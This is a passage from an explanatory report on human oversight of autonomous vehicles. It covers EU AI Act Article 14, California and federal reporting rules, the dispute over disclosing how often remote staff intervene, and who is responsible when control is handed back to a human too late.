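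Even where it applies, Article 14 does not require an agent to ask for help. A system that never started a handover could comply if a human could monitor and stop it effectively. The article sets no limits for response times or missed handovers, so an assessor would have to choose them for each use.

Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The criticism is fair, because an operator worn down by constant requests may know all about automation bias and still approve a bad action. Planting errors for the operator to catch would test the oversight far better than checking whether the operator had attended a course.

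California regulates remote staff more directly. Zoox says its training and monitoring meet the state's requirements for remote operators, and Nuro, another driverless-vehicle company, says the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. The state's 30-second limit for answering calls from first responders is easy to test, but it doesn't cover requests from cars. California also obtained Waymo's count of long stops after the blackout, a measure of idle time that companies rarely publish.

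Federal regulators mainly see crashes. The US crash-reporting order counts automation as involved if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, which is more than 800 metres of driving at 65 mph. A company therefore cannot keep a crash out of the data by handing control to the driver five seconds beforehand. But the order would not count automation as involved if a driver took over badly and crashed 40 seconds later.

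The order also leaves out failures that cause no crash, such as the wrong answer about the school bus or a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. The written descriptions of crashes can still be useful. Zoox says its own would mention any part remote staff played, and neither Zoox nor Waymo asks the regulator to keep its descriptions confidential.

### The dispute over how often humans step in

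Senator Markey asked companies how often their vehicles ask for help and how often a human's input changes the driving plan. Some of those that declined to answer gave reasons. Waymo argued that the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that the raw number was not material because its cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility said that its rate kept changing and that companies had no standard way of counting, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets.

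The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that the public deserves to know how much the companies' vehicles depend on people, because the companies make bold claims about autonomy and safety. The office also considers the figures essential for judging risk. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the senator asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate.

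May Mobility's concern about comparisons is reasonable. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a path around an obstacle, and a company that counted both would seem to need more help than one that counted only requests about obstacles. Agreeing on definitions would be a better response than withholding the counts. Regulators could require separate counts for requests that concern driving, requests that change the vehicle's plan, and requests that leave it standing in traffic.

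The senator's office is right to want handover request rates, but a high rate may only mean that the cars request handovers as a precaution. If regulators published only this rate, they would reward companies whose cars made few requests, including those whose cars should have made more. Regulators also need data on missed handovers and outcomes.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to confidential reporting than to public reporting. Aurora offered the senator's staff a protected briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels. A regulator could collect detailed figures privately, check them against the logs, and publish only a few safety measures for each company.

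### Responsibility when control arrives too late

A human may be given control only seconds before a crash and then blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the pilots, even though the automation had handed them control in a confusing situation.

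A simulator test can help show whether the driver or the handover's designer was mainly at fault for a crash. Suppose a driver crashes after a two-second warning, and 90 of 100 trained drivers given the same warning in a simulator also crash. The driver did no worse than most trained people would, so the main fault would lie with whoever designed the handover. If 95 of the 100 coped, the driver's own conduct would deserve much closer attention.

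The reply is that a human in charge must remain accountable. If a late handover excused operators completely, they would have less reason to stay ready, and an injured person might find the company blaming the operator and the operator blaming the machine. A driver who falls asleep after agreeing to stay available has done something wrong before any warning sounds, and a supervisor who takes on too many vehicles may have as well.

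These positions are easier to reconcile if being answerable does not always mean being at fault. An operator can owe an honest account of what they saw and did, and still not deserve punishment for failing to do the impossible. The same applies to managers, who should have to explain the number of staff, the time limits and the information on the screen. Aurora says it investigates how an operator's error occurred and may then change its tools or procedures. This approach is more likely to prevent the next error than retraining the operator alone.

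Remote assistance makes it harder to say who is in charge. Koopman argues that supplying even one additional input can make somebody a driver. On this view, a Waymo car might drop for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, which needs no human driver within set conditions, to Level 2, which a human must supervise. The assistant would then have a driver's responsibility but only a remote view of the road, which is close to what Elish warns about.

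Waymo says its driving system is in control at all times. If so, the company can't treat a remote worker's wrong answer as a full explanation for what the car did next. Waymo chose the question, the pictures and the time available, and it designed the car to act on the reply.

To assign responsibility fairly, investigators need to know when the agent first detected trouble, when it requested help, what the operator could see, and when the reply took effect. Aurora's recordings start when a specialist opens the remote-assistance software, so an investigator would also need the truck's own log to find out how long the request had been waiting.
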